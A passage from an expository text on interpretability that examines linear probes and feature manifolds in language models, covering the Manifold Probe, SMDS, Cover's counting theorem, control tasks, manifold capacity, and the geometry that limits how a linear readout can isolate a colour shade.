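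In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one were close to the true distribution. The activations for distributions with different means lay along a smooth but strongly curved line.

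The team trained a classifier to tell apart nine means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. The nine weight vectors changed so gradually from one mean to the next that the vector for 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400 without further training. We wouldn't expect this of unrelated classes such as cats and raccoons.

They also found that a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means, and they attribute this to the curvature. This is weaker evidence for curvature than it seems unless the threshold is adjusted for each pair, because even on a straight line, a threshold at 325 would put both 400 and 450 on the same side.

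Attempts to change the model's behaviour show the curvature more directly. The team moved activations for a mean of 300 along the straight line towards those for 700. When the predictions averaged 500, they were spread much too widely. Following the curve instead kept the spread closer to the intended one. The colour disk shows the same effect, since the midpoint of the straight line from red to green is (0.25, 0.43, 1), a yellow at only half saturation.

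A family of classifiers has two limitations. It divides a continuous feature into separate classes, and its vectors describe how to read each value, not where the model represents it, a distinction that Sarfati and colleagues stress.

### How the Manifold Probe works

Modell designed the Manifold Probe to fill both gaps. It models each activation as x = φ(z) + η, where η is everything else in the activation, and assumes that η is statistically independent of z. The equation has no term for the feature's intensity, so the method suits examples in which the feature is about equally strong.

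An ordinary regression probe for release dates fixes its target, the year, and looks for w and b. The Manifold Probe looks for the target as well. It chooses a function f, a vector w and a constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

The sum runs over the training examples and measures how badly the probe predicts f. The next term is the ridge penalty, and the last penalises functions that are not smooth. With these terms alone, the best solution would be f = 0 and w = 0, which fits perfectly but is uninformative, so Modell requires f to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1 over the examples. After finding the most readable function f₁, the method searches for the most readable function f₂ that is uncorrelated with f₁, and so on.

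For a noiseless flat hue circle with evenly spread hues, the method would return cos θ and sin θ, or the same pair shifted by some angle. It would find no third function, which would show that the circle is flat.

The w's still show only how to read the manifold. To find where it lies, a second regression predicts the activations from each function, by choosing u and c to minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − u·f_k(zᵢ) − c‖²

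The solution u_k is the average of f_k(zᵢ)·(xᵢ − x̄), where x̄ is the mean activation. It shows how the activation moves, on average, when f_k rises by one. The estimated manifold is then

φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

Searching over all possible functions sounds difficult, but the problem has an exact solution. Modell writes f(z) = β·h(z), where h(z) lists the values of many fixed, smooth curves (splines) and β holds their weights. For any given β, the best w comes from ridge regression. Substituting it leaves a problem in β alone, and the solutions are the eigenvectors with the smallest ν in

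Mβ = νΣβ, where M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and Σ = HᵀH/n

Each of the n rows of H is h(zᵢ) for one example, with the average subtracted. The matrix A turns any list of targets into the ridge regression's predictions of them, so (I − A)Hβ is the part of f that the regression fails to predict from the activations. S is the penalty on wiggles. Without the two penalties, ν/n is the fraction of f's variance that the best linear probe misses, or 1 − R² on the training data. Sorting the eigenvectors by increasing ν therefore lists the functions from most to least readable.

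The assumption that η is independent of z may not hold. The second regression estimates how the *average* activation changes with z, so if the songs in a dataset tend to be newer than the books, φ̂ will include part of the difference between songs and books. Similarly, place names in the American Southwest are more often Spanish, so a map of the United States could contain some information about language. The method can't separate these correlated properties from the feature itself unless the dataset separates them.

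### Dates and places in Llama 2

Modell tested the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with two datasets that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. One has 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other has 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell gave the model a short text for each item, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and recorded the activation at the last token. Modell trained the probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half.

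For release dates, the most readable function at every layer was almost the year itself, and its R² on test data stayed close to that of an ordinary probe for the year. Gurnee and Tegmark's choice of target was therefore about as good as possible, though the probe found other readable functions at each layer. For places, the most readable function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude, so the coordinates people use were not quite the easiest to read from the model. Three functions of location were much more readable than the rest at every layer.

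Any set of functions can be rotated into another set that spans the same space. Modell used a standard rotation (Varimax) that makes each function close to zero over most of its range. After this rotation, each of the five best functions of time concentrated on part of the period, and Modell concludes that the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s are approximately linearly separated. Many of the 32 best functions of location concentrated on individual states. None of the probes behind these results used decades or states as labels.

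The manifold view predicts this, since a bent timeline or map lets a linear probe read local functions in addition to the coordinates. But the readout is only approximate. At layer 16, the five rotated functions of time had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44, so a linear probe misses more than half of the variance in each. The probe recovers the gradual course of time better than any single decade.

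Modell also points out that the method needs many more examples than the activation has entries, which might mean tens of thousands of examples for the largest models. Llama 2-7b's activations have 4,096 entries, so training on half the works gives 3.6 examples per entry, and training on half the places gives only 2.1. When there are too few examples, Modell suggests first reducing the activations to their main principal components. That could remove some of the manifold's shape, because fine bends tend to lie in the smaller components.

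### Steering along the timeline

A manifold that a probe finds might still play no part in the model's answers. To test this, Modell fitted a three-dimensional timeline at each of the 32 layers and used it to change the model's answers about release dates. For a target year z, the intervention was

x ← x + 100·φ̂(z)

at the last token of the title. The test covered 1,400 works, 200 from each decade. Each prompt went through 2,240 interventions, one for every combination of 32 layers and 70 target years, and Modell recorded the probability of every answer from 1945 to 2025. An intervention counted as effective to the extent that the model gave a year within two years of the target.

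The interventions had some success. Their effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade the work came out. It dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, presumably because the model had already passed the date to later tokens. Success also varied a good deal with the target year. Except when the target was in the 1950s, the model still answered with a year about as often as before, so the interventions mostly changed the date without preventing an answer.

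This shows that the subspace has a causal role, which no R² could establish. It is less clear that the *curve* matters, because the experiment compares steering only with no steering, not with steering along the straight direction for the year. For any single target year, the intervention is an ordinary steering vector with a large multiplier. It adds the target year without removing the original, so it seems to work by making the target far stronger. Olah's picture of values as rays would predict the same result. The manifold's contribution is that a single fit provides a vector for every target year.

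### Shapes that change with the question

So far we have assumed that a model has one manifold for each feature. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, give some reason to doubt this. Their method, SMDS for short, starts from a proposed shape, such as a line, a circle or a set of clusters. The shape fixes an ideal distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between every two labels. SMDS then looks for a linear projection W that reproduces these distances, by minimising

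Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of examples. The remaining mismatch on held-out examples, called stress, measures how well the shape fits.

The team gave language models short texts in which three people each did something on a certain date, and then the start of an answer. When the answer depended on the order of the dates ("The first person that took a bus was"), the circle generally fitted best. When it depended on the season ("The only person born in spring is"), the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead, although those at the date itself still formed a circle. In other tests, durations fitted a logarithmic line, and cities fitted a sphere better than the flat map implied by a pair of latitude and longitude probes.

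The researchers tested whether the models used these subspaces by adding random noise at the date token in the first layer. Noise in the SMDS subspace lowered accuracy even when that subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. Like Modell's steering, this experiment shows that the subspace carries the date but does not test the shape within it. A better fit also correlated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51), but only for the three Llama models that performed above chance.

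The change from circle to clusters may partly reflect the method. SMDS searches for the projection that best matches each proposed shape, and a curve that bends through enough dimensions can look like a circle in one projection and a row of clusters in another. Rival shapes often had similar scores, and Tiblias and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several valid arrangements at once.

Either way, the result limits what anyone can infer from a single fitted manifold. If the model turns a circle of dates into clusters of seasons by the end of the prompt, a probe for 10 March that works on the date's tokens may fail there, because the model may have kept only "spring".

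## The case that a successful probe shows little about the model

Sceptics of probing doubt that a good probe score is evidence about the model, an assumption both previous views share even though they disagree about what the score shows. The sceptics argue that a wide layer lets a probe succeed at almost anything, and that even when a probe detects information the model does carry, the model may never use it.

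### How many labellings a flat boundary can separate

Take N activations with d entries each and label every one "orange" or "not orange". There are 2^N ways to do this. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many of these labellings a flat boundary through the origin can separate:

L(N, d) = 2·Σ C(N−1, k), with k running from 0 to d−1

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. Otherwise, their positions don't matter.

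Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. For any separable labelling of the first N points, if one of its boundaries can pass through the new point, tilting that boundary slightly puts the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Requiring a boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so L(N, d−1) of the old labellings produce two new ones. This gives L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1), and the formula follows.

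For ten points, which have 1,024 labellings, the counts are as follows.

| Dimensions | Separable labellings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92 | 9% |
| 5 | 512 | 50% |
| 7 | 932 | 91% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% |

The share is exactly one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, d. A probe's constant b adds one to d because it acts like a weight on an extra entry that always equals 1.

If we have one activation for each of fifty colour names, in a layer with 4,096 entries, a linear probe can separate all 2^50 labellings (about a million billion). It can separate the orange shades from the rest, but it can also separate any 25 names we choose at random. Even 100 sentences per name give only 5,000 activations, well below the 8,194 at which half of all labellings are separable, so a probe could almost certainly fit a random label for every sentence.

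Cover's full count assumes that the points are in general position. If the fifty activations lay exactly on the colour disk with its constant third coordinate, they would span only three dimensions, however wide the layer. At most 2,452 labellings would then be separable, or about one in 460 billion. For fifty pure hues on the rim, these are the labellings in which the hues named "orange" form one unbroken arc. Success with such a labelling would be informative. But real activations also contain other features and noise. Even a little independent noise in every entry puts the samples in general position, so the full count applies to the training data. Separating points by tiny differences in noise takes very large weights, which is another reason for the ridge penalty.

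### What held-out examples rule out

Researchers should not judge a probe on its training data, but how well this answers the objection depends on what they hold out.

Suppose the test set contains new sentences with the same fifty names. A probe that relied on the noise in individual activations will do no better than chance, but one that learned an arbitrary label for each *name* will still succeed, because the name has a recognisable effect on the activation in any sentence.

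Holding out shades from training makes the test harder. A probe cannot predict randomly assigned labels for unseen names better than chance, so success on unseen shades means that the labels follow some regularity in the activations. Modell's tests on dates and places likewise used works and places outside the training half. But the regularity may not be colour. If "burnt orange" is in the training set and "blood orange" is in the test set, a probe can succeed by detecting the word "orange". It could also rely on associations with pumpkins and autumn leaves, depending on what the contrast set contains.

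### Random labels as a yardstick

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by memorising words. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word in a sentence had. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and gave the word that tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. They drew tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so that guessing common tags would be about equally accurate in both tasks.

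A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The best possible score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus correct guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
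| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The results favour linear probes over more flexible ones, but the linear probe's 71 percent accuracy on random tags is still high. Accuracy alone also hid a difference between networks. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Alain and Bengio had likened probes to thermometers, while Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials.

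The rank-10 probe must compute all 45 scores from only ten directions. It lost 0.2 points on the real task and 7.2 on the control, so the extra capacity had mostly been used for memorising. For colour, we could train one classifier for fifty shades and limit it to rank 3, the number of directions that the colour disk needs. If the classifier succeeded, we could rule out that it had learned fifty unrelated lookups. But this doesn't help with a single probe for orange, which already has rank one and whose direction can still lie anywhere in 4,096 dimensions.

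Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in a control task, so the best model for the control task just memorises each word's tag. A probe's score on that task may therefore reveal little about how it solves the real one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. Activations contain the word's identity, so a random tag for each word can partly be read from the model too. The paper's prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags and would have counted as the least selective of those compared, although another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to selectivity that also accounts for how complex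 the mapping from activations to labels must be.

A good control therefore has to match the suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. Early states work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. To test this, the team trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position alone can't explain. A similar control for colours could shuffle labels among equally common colour names.

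*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, says high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This seems too strong. A probe that detects the word "orange" in "burnt orange" would fit the real labels more accurately than random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it had not found a shade.

### Properties that the probe assembles

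A probe that passes all of these tests may still detect something that the model never represents as a unit. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of a model that represents "red" and "triangle" as separate directions. A linear probe on their sum can seem to reveal a "red triangle" feature.

Let u and v be orthogonal directions of length one for "red" and "triangle". With w = u + v and b = −1.5, the probe gives these outputs:

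| Input | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | u + v | 0.5 |
| Red circle | u | −0.5 |
| Blue triangle | v | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | 0 | −1.5 |

The probe is positive only for red triangles, and it will correctly classify every new red triangle of normal intensity. Testing it on held-out examples therefore can't show whether the model itself represents "red triangle", and limiting the probe's rank can't either. Control labels help a little if we assign them to the four combinations of colour and shape. By Cover's formula, a linear probe can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings of those combinations (d = 3, including the constant), so picking out red triangles is an easy test.

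A better check is to compute

(red triangle) − (red circle) − (blue triangle) + (blue circle)

using the average activation for each combination. If the model only adds the two directions, the result is zero, up to noise. Anything else means that the model represents something about the combination itself, though perhaps not in a form that it uses.

How serious this objection is depends on what the probe is meant to show. Olah can accept it because he already grants that orange has no privileged ray.

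More flexible probes can compute much more on their own. As an extreme case, Gurnee and colleagues imagine using GPT-3 as the "probe" and training it only on the vectors for the input tokens. It could find any property, whether or not the model under study represented it. Hewitt and Liang suspected a milder case in their own data. Their probes with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake that linear probes made less often. They suggest that the flexible probe had detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately, then combined the two.

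Gurnee and colleagues restricted probes to a few neurons, which limits what a probe can build by combining them. This method cast doubt on one apparent success. A probe for false statements did poorly with few neurons but reached 90 percent accuracy with about 1,024. The team thinks the probe had detected a response to unexpected words rather than falsehood.

Neuroscientists know a related problem as "decoding from the retina". Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, explain that when each stage of a system depends only on the one before, anything decodable at a late stage is also decodable earlier, given a flexible enough decoder. We could in principle recover a face from signals in the retina, but the retina doesn't recognise faces. This is less of a worry with linear probes, because they can only find what is already in a fairly accessible form, which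 is the usual argument for using them and a good one. But later layers can also read information non-linearly, and decodable information isn't always relevant to the task. To illustrate the second point, Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property that researchers had inserted at random into half the inputs.

### Manifold capacity

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, turned separability, so far treated here as a yes-or-no property, into a quantity. A class is rarely a single point. The word "orange" produces a different activation in every sentence, and a probe has to put this whole cloud of activations on the correct side of its boundary. Chung and colleagues call each cloud an object manifold. It contains the variation *within* one class, unlike the feature manifolds of the earlier sections, such as the colour disk,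 which contains the variation between shades.

Imagine P such clouds at random places in d dimensions, each with a random label. *Manifold capacity*, written α, is the largest ratio P/d at which a flat boundary can still typically separate them. For single points α is 2, which agrees with Cover's formula. Larger clouds lower it. If each cloud is a line segment that extends a distance R on either side of its centre, relative to the spacing of the centres, then

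1/α = 1/2 + (2/π)·arctan R

The capacity falls from 2 at R = 0 to 1 at R = 1 and approaches 2/3 as the segments become endless lines. An endless line stays on one side of a boundary only if it is parallel to the boundary, so w must be orthogonal to all P lines. This leaves d − P dimensions in which to separate P points. Since the capacity for points is 2, the limit is P = 2(d − P), which gives P = 2d/3.

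Clouds that vary in more directions are harder still. For balls with D dimensions and R = 1, the capacity is 2/(D + 1). Fifty colour names would need 25 dimensions if each were a point, but 275 if each were a ten-dimensional ball of this size. A layer of 4,096 has room for about 745 such balls. So if colour names behaved like the random clouds of the theory, a probe could learn a random label for each of several hundred names and get it right in every context. This is why a test on new sentences with old names is so weak. (Real colour names are related to one another, and the theory covers only whether a boundary exists, not whether a probe can find it from a limited sample.)

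### Readable after the model has moved on

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) used capacity to follow information through a model's reasoning. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, a small language model, 256 nested logical expressions like "(True and False) or (True xor True)", but with 31 operations each. When the model wrote out its solution one operation at a time, it got every step right in 98 percent of cases. Without written steps, it gave the right final answer only 59 percent of the time.

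At fixed points in the written solution, the team grouped the 256 activations by whether a given operation came out true or false. They calculated N*, the average number of dimensions a random subspace needs for a flat boundary to separate the two groups. With two groups, the capacity is 2/N*. Random labels on 256 points would need about 128 dimensions by Cover's count. A property that the model represents in an easily separable form should need far fewer. This calculation involves no training, so it avoids the choices of penalty and test set that affect a probe's score.

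The capacity for an operation's result rose sharply just before the model wrote that result, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, but by less, when a later operation needed the result. A trained linear probe could still recover the result with more than 90 percent accuracy while the model worked through the next two operations. Chun and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in capacity when the model judged applicants against eligibility rules written in ordinary prose, and they also saw it in two other models on the logic task.

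They call what the probe measures *retention* and what capacity measures *readiness*. On this reading, a probe for an earlier result succeeds because the information is still somewhere in the activation, although the model has stopped making it available for use. This is probably the sceptics' best evidence from a language model, because the probe isn't memorising or assembling anything, yet its success shows little about what the model is doing at that moment.

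The second rise might have happened only because the model was about to write the earlier results again. To check this, the team had the model write asterisks in place of the values it was combining. The capacity for those values still rose, which suggests that the calculation itself needed them.

But capacity doesn't directly measure use either. It can fall when new information enters the activation and widens both clouds, even if the model stores the old result as before. A later layer might still read that result along a single direction, as the probe does, even when random subspaces rarely preserve it. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that in using this measure they assume the model works mainly through linear separability, and they have not tested it on open-ended reasoning or on models with 70 billion parameters or more. To find out whether the model depends on the old result at a given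 moment, researchers would have to change that result in the activation and measure the effect on the answer.

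## Can a linear readout single out one shade?

Even if the model does use its colour disk, which sceptics doubt, geometry limits what one probe can do with it. As we saw, a probe along pure orange gives a higher reading for a slightly stronger red than for orange itself. A researcher can try a different weight vector, a threshold or a set of probes, but whether this works depends on the shape of the manifold. If we leave out other features, every activation has the form x = s·φ(z), and we can work out the answer exactly.

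### One direction on a flat circle

On the flat hue circle, φ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ). A probe along the target hue θ₀ has the weights w = (cos θ₀, sin θ₀), and its reading is

w·x = s·(cos θ₀ cos θ + sin θ₀ sin θ) = s·cos(θ − θ₀)

So the response curve is a cosine wave with its peak at the target, and intensity stretches the whole wave.

| Distance from the target hue | Reading at full strength | Reading at half strength |
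|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 180° | −1.00 | −0.50 |

The curve is almost flat near its peak, so a hue 15° from the target reads only 3 percent lower. A full-strength hue 60° away reads 0.5, the same as the target hue at half strength. For an orange probe, a reading of 0.5 could mean weak orange, a somewhat stronger yellow or a full-strength yellow-green. All the activations with that reading lie on one straight line at right angles to w. A single type of light-sensitive cell in the eye has the same problem, because a bright light of a colour it responds to weakly can excite it as much as a dim light of the colour it responds to most strongly.

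A threshold doesn't solve this. If the probe accepts readings above 0.966, which is cos 15°, it accepts hues within 15° of the target at strength 1, within 29° at strength 1.1, and within 61° at strength 2. Below strength 0.966 it rejects even the target. With a threshold of zero, the probe accepts the same hues at every strength, but they cover half the circle.

How much this matters depends on how much the intensity varies. To exclude a hue at distance α, the weakest orange must get a higher reading than the strongest example of that hue:

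s_min > s_max·cos α

Chung and colleagues note that the readings along a straight segment are most extreme at its ends, so only the two extreme strengths need checking. If strength varies by 10 percent either way, cos α must be below 0.9/1.1 ≈ 0.82, so the probe can't cleanly exclude hues closer than 35°. If the strongest example is twice as strong as the weakest, the limit is 60°.

Neural circuits can narrow a neuron's tuning to colour. Christenson, Sanz Diez and colleagues (2024), in *Hue selectivity from recurrent circuitry in Drosophila*, measured how neurons in fruit flies respond across the flies' colour space. On an index where 1 means that a neuron responds to only one direction in that space, two types of neuron scored about 0.65, while the light-sensitive cells that feed into the circuit scored between 0.25 and 0.5. In the team's model, the narrow tuning came from recurrent connections,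 which carry signals back into the circuit, and disrupting these connections in living flies supported this explanation. A linear probe cannot use a non-linear circuit like this one, so its selectivity has to come from the shape of the manifold.

### Lifting the disk off the origin

The colour disk with its constant third coordinate, φ(θ, r) = (r cos θ, r sin θ, 1), removes the confusion for pure hues. The third entry of x is now s itself, so a probe can subtract a threshold that grows with the intensity. With w = (cos θ₀, sin θ₀, −0.95) and b = 0,

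w·x = s·(r·cos(θ − θ₀) − 0.95)

Since s is positive, the sign depends only on the bracket. For pure hues, where r = 1, the bracket is positive when the cosine exceeds 0.95, which happens when the hue is within about 18° of the target. The same hues pass at a tenth of full strength and at ten times full strength.

The drawback is a very small margin. At full strength, the target's reading is only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. Dividing by the length of w, which is 1.38, gives a distance of 0.036 from the boundary. This is small compared with the activation's length of 1.41, so noise can easily push the target across.

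The table shows how quickly this gets worse by listing how often the probe misses a perfect example of its target hue after we add independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each entry of x.

| Accepts pure hues within | Third weight | Margin at full strength | Missed at full strength | Missed at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | −0.50 | 0.447 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
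| 45° | −0.71 | 0.239 | under 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 30° | −0.87 | 0.101 | 2% | 16% |
| 18° | −0.95 | 0.036 | 23% | 36% |
| 10° | −0.985 | 0.011 | 41% | 46% |

Tossing a coin would miss 50 percent. The noise level is hypothetical, but the pattern follows from the shape of the cosine. At a small angle α (in radians) from its peak, the cosine has fallen by about α²/2, so halving the range of accepted hues cuts the margin to about a quarter.

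Lifting the disk higher hardly helps. If we keep every pure hue's vector at length one, a higher disk must also be smaller, and the best possible margin is tan²(α/2). For α = 18°, this is about 0.025, which our disk already reaches once we divide its vectors by their length.

### Why pale orange stays out of reach

The probe above accepts only shades near the rim. Pale orange, with a hue of 30° and a saturation of 0.5, lies at (0.43, 0.25, 1). The pure hues 60° to either side are a rose at (0.87, −0.50, 1) and a yellow-green at (0, 1, 1). Their average is exactly the position of pale orange.

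A linear function of an average is the average of the function's values. So whatever w and b the researcher chooses,

reading(pale orange) = ½·reading(rose) + ½·reading(yellow-green)

An average can't be greater than both of the numbers that go into it. Either rose or yellow-green must therefore score at least as high as pale orange, so it will pass any threshold that pale orange passes. More training data can't change this. Pink has the same problem if we treat it as a pale red, because either pure magenta or pure yellow will always score at least as high.

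A point of a set is *exposed* if some linear function has a strictly higher value there than anywhere else in the set. On the colour disk, only the pure hues on the rim are exposed. The *convex hull* of a set contains every weighted average of its points, and a point strictly inside the hull is never exposed. Whether a linear probe can separate two sets depends only on their hulls, which Chung and colleagues use in their theory. The hull of the rim is the whole disk, so a probe that is negative for every pure hue is also negative for every paler shade inside the rim.

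The same obstacle can arise inside a language model. An attention head assigns each token a vector called a key, and gives the most attention to the token whose key has the largest dot product with a query vector. In *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) prove that a key inside the convex hull of the others can never receive the most attention. They trained a four-layer language model with only eight dimensions and without the usual step that gives all activations the same length, and found that this was true of between 32 and 51 percent of the keys in each layer.

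Larger models mostly avoid this problem. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for vocabulary tokens that could never be a model's most likely output. They found some in 13 of 150 models, all of them translation models, and the tokens were mostly rare and noisy. Brody and colleagues likewise expect few trapped keys in wide models, because a vector is less likely to fall inside the hull of the others in higher dimensions. But extra width doesn't help with pale orange, because our colour disk spans three dimensions however wide the layer is, and pale orange is always inside it.

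### Bending the disk into a bowl

The argument about averages breaks down if the disk is curved. Let z = (r cos θ, r sin θ) be a shade's position on the disk, and add a fourth coordinate equal to r²:

φ(z) = (r cos θ, r sin θ, 1, r²)

The disk is now a bowl with grey at the bottom and the pure hues around the rim. Rose and yellow-green both have a fourth coordinate of 1, and so does their average. Pale orange has a fourth coordinate of 0.25, so it no longer coincides with that average.

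To build a probe for any shade z₀, put the weights 2z₀ on the first two coordinates, 0 on the third and −1 on the fourth. At full strength, its reading is

w·φ(z) = 2z₀·z − |z|² = |z₀|² − |z − z₀|²

The last expression contains the squared distance from z to z₀, so the reading is highest at z₀ and falls with distance in every direction. A probe for pale orange gives 0.25 for pale orange, 0 for pure orange and grey, and −0.5 for rose and yellow-green. Changing the third weight from 0 to −0.16 adds a threshold that works at every intensity, so that the probe is positive only for shades within 0.3 of pale orange on a disk of radius 1.

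Pale orange's margin is now 0.063, but the bend has to be large enough. If the fourth coordinate were 0.1r², its weight would have to be −10, and the margin would fall to 0.009.

If all the vectors φ(z) have length one, as in the convention of Modell and colleagues, every point is exposed. The probe w = φ(z₀) gives 1 at z₀ and less everywhere else, because the dot product of two different vectors of length one is below 1. For the same reason, when the small language model that Brody and colleagues trained normalised its activations to equal lengths, the share of keys that could never come first fell to zero.

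But giving all the vectors equal length does not guarantee that a probe can single out a shade when intensity varies. If we divide each point of the lifted disk by its length, the disk becomes part of a sphere, and a probe along pale orange now gives 1 for pale orange, 0.95 for pure orange and 0.79 for rose. Pale orange scores highest, but dividing by length has not changed any shade's direction. Pale orange's direction still lies between those of rose and yellow-green, so a probe that accepts pale orange at every intensity must also accept one of them. A probe can isolate a shade at every intensity only if that shade's vector is not a sum of positive multiples of other shades' vectors. On the flat circle, every hue's vector is such a sum. For example, orange points in the same direction as red plus yellow.

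| Shape | Shades a probe can rank first at equal strength | Shades a threshold can isolate at every strength |
|---|---|---|
| Flat hue circle | All hues | None |
| Lifted disk | Pure hues | Pure hues |
| Lifted disk with every vector at length one | All shades | Pure hues |
| Bowl | All shades | All shades |

Normalisation in a real model doesn't quite produce the case in the third row, because it fixes the length of the whole activation. The part that encodes colour can still vary in length, depending on what else the activation contains.

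### More waves, narrower peaks

For pure hues, bending adds waves with more peaks per turn. On the circle bent through six dimensions, the probe w = φ(θ₀) gives a full-strength hue at distance d from the target the reading

(cos d + cos 2d + cos 3d)/3

All three waves peak at the target. Further away they get out of step, so their sum falls much faster than a single cosine.

| Distance from the target hue | Flat circle | Bent circle |
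|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| 74° | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| 90° | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| 128° | −0.62 | 0.02 |
| 180° | −1.00 | −0.33 |

The half-width, which is the distance at which the reading falls to half its peak, shrinks from 60° to about 28.5°. Five waves would reduce it to 19° and ten waves to 10°, but each wave takes two dimensions. Intensity still matters, but less. A full-strength hue 30° away now gives the same reading as the target at 46 percent strength, compared with 87 percent on the flat circle.

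The extra waves also make the threshold on the lifted circle much less sensitive to noise. If we add a constant coordinate of 1 to the bent circle and again accept only hues within 18°, the margin is 0.175, almost five times the margin with one wave. With the same noise as before, the probe misses its target less than 0.1 percent of the time at full strength and 4 percent at half strength.

In exchange, the response curve gains side lobes. It reaches its minimum at 74°, rises to just above zero at 128° and then falls again. An orange probe therefore gives a lower reading for a green than for the blue on the opposite side of the wheel, so a very low reading doesn't mean a very different hue.

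Side lobes appear because a narrow peak requires many waves, and a low-dimensional manifold has only a few. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, start with 150 vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps only the largest waves, so the similarity between two vectors dips below zero and then rises again as they get farther apart around the circle. The team calls this ringing and also found it in probes on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

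A probe can suppress the lobes by weighting the waves unequally. The combination

(1 + 1.5·cos d + cos 2d + 0.5·cos 3d)/4

is 1 at the target and never negative. Its peak is wider, however. To compare the curves fairly, we need a measure of width that doesn't change when someone adds a constant. *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells*, a modelling study of colour-selective neurons, uses one: the angle at which the response has fallen halfway from its peak to its value 90° away. On this measure the plain cosine has a width of 60°, three equal waves have 34°, and the version without negative lobes has 41°.

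With more waves, one probe can also pick out several separate hues. For any three hues θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, the product

−(1 − cos(θ − θ₁))·(1 − cos(θ − θ₂))·(1 − cos(θ − θ₃))

is zero at those hues and negative at all others. Multiplied out, it is a constant plus waves with up to three peaks per turn, which is exactly what a probe on the bent circle with a constant coordinate can read. Adding a small positive amount makes the reading positive near the three hues and nowhere else. So a probe could detect "orange, green or violet" as if it were a single category, even though nothing in the model groups those hues together.

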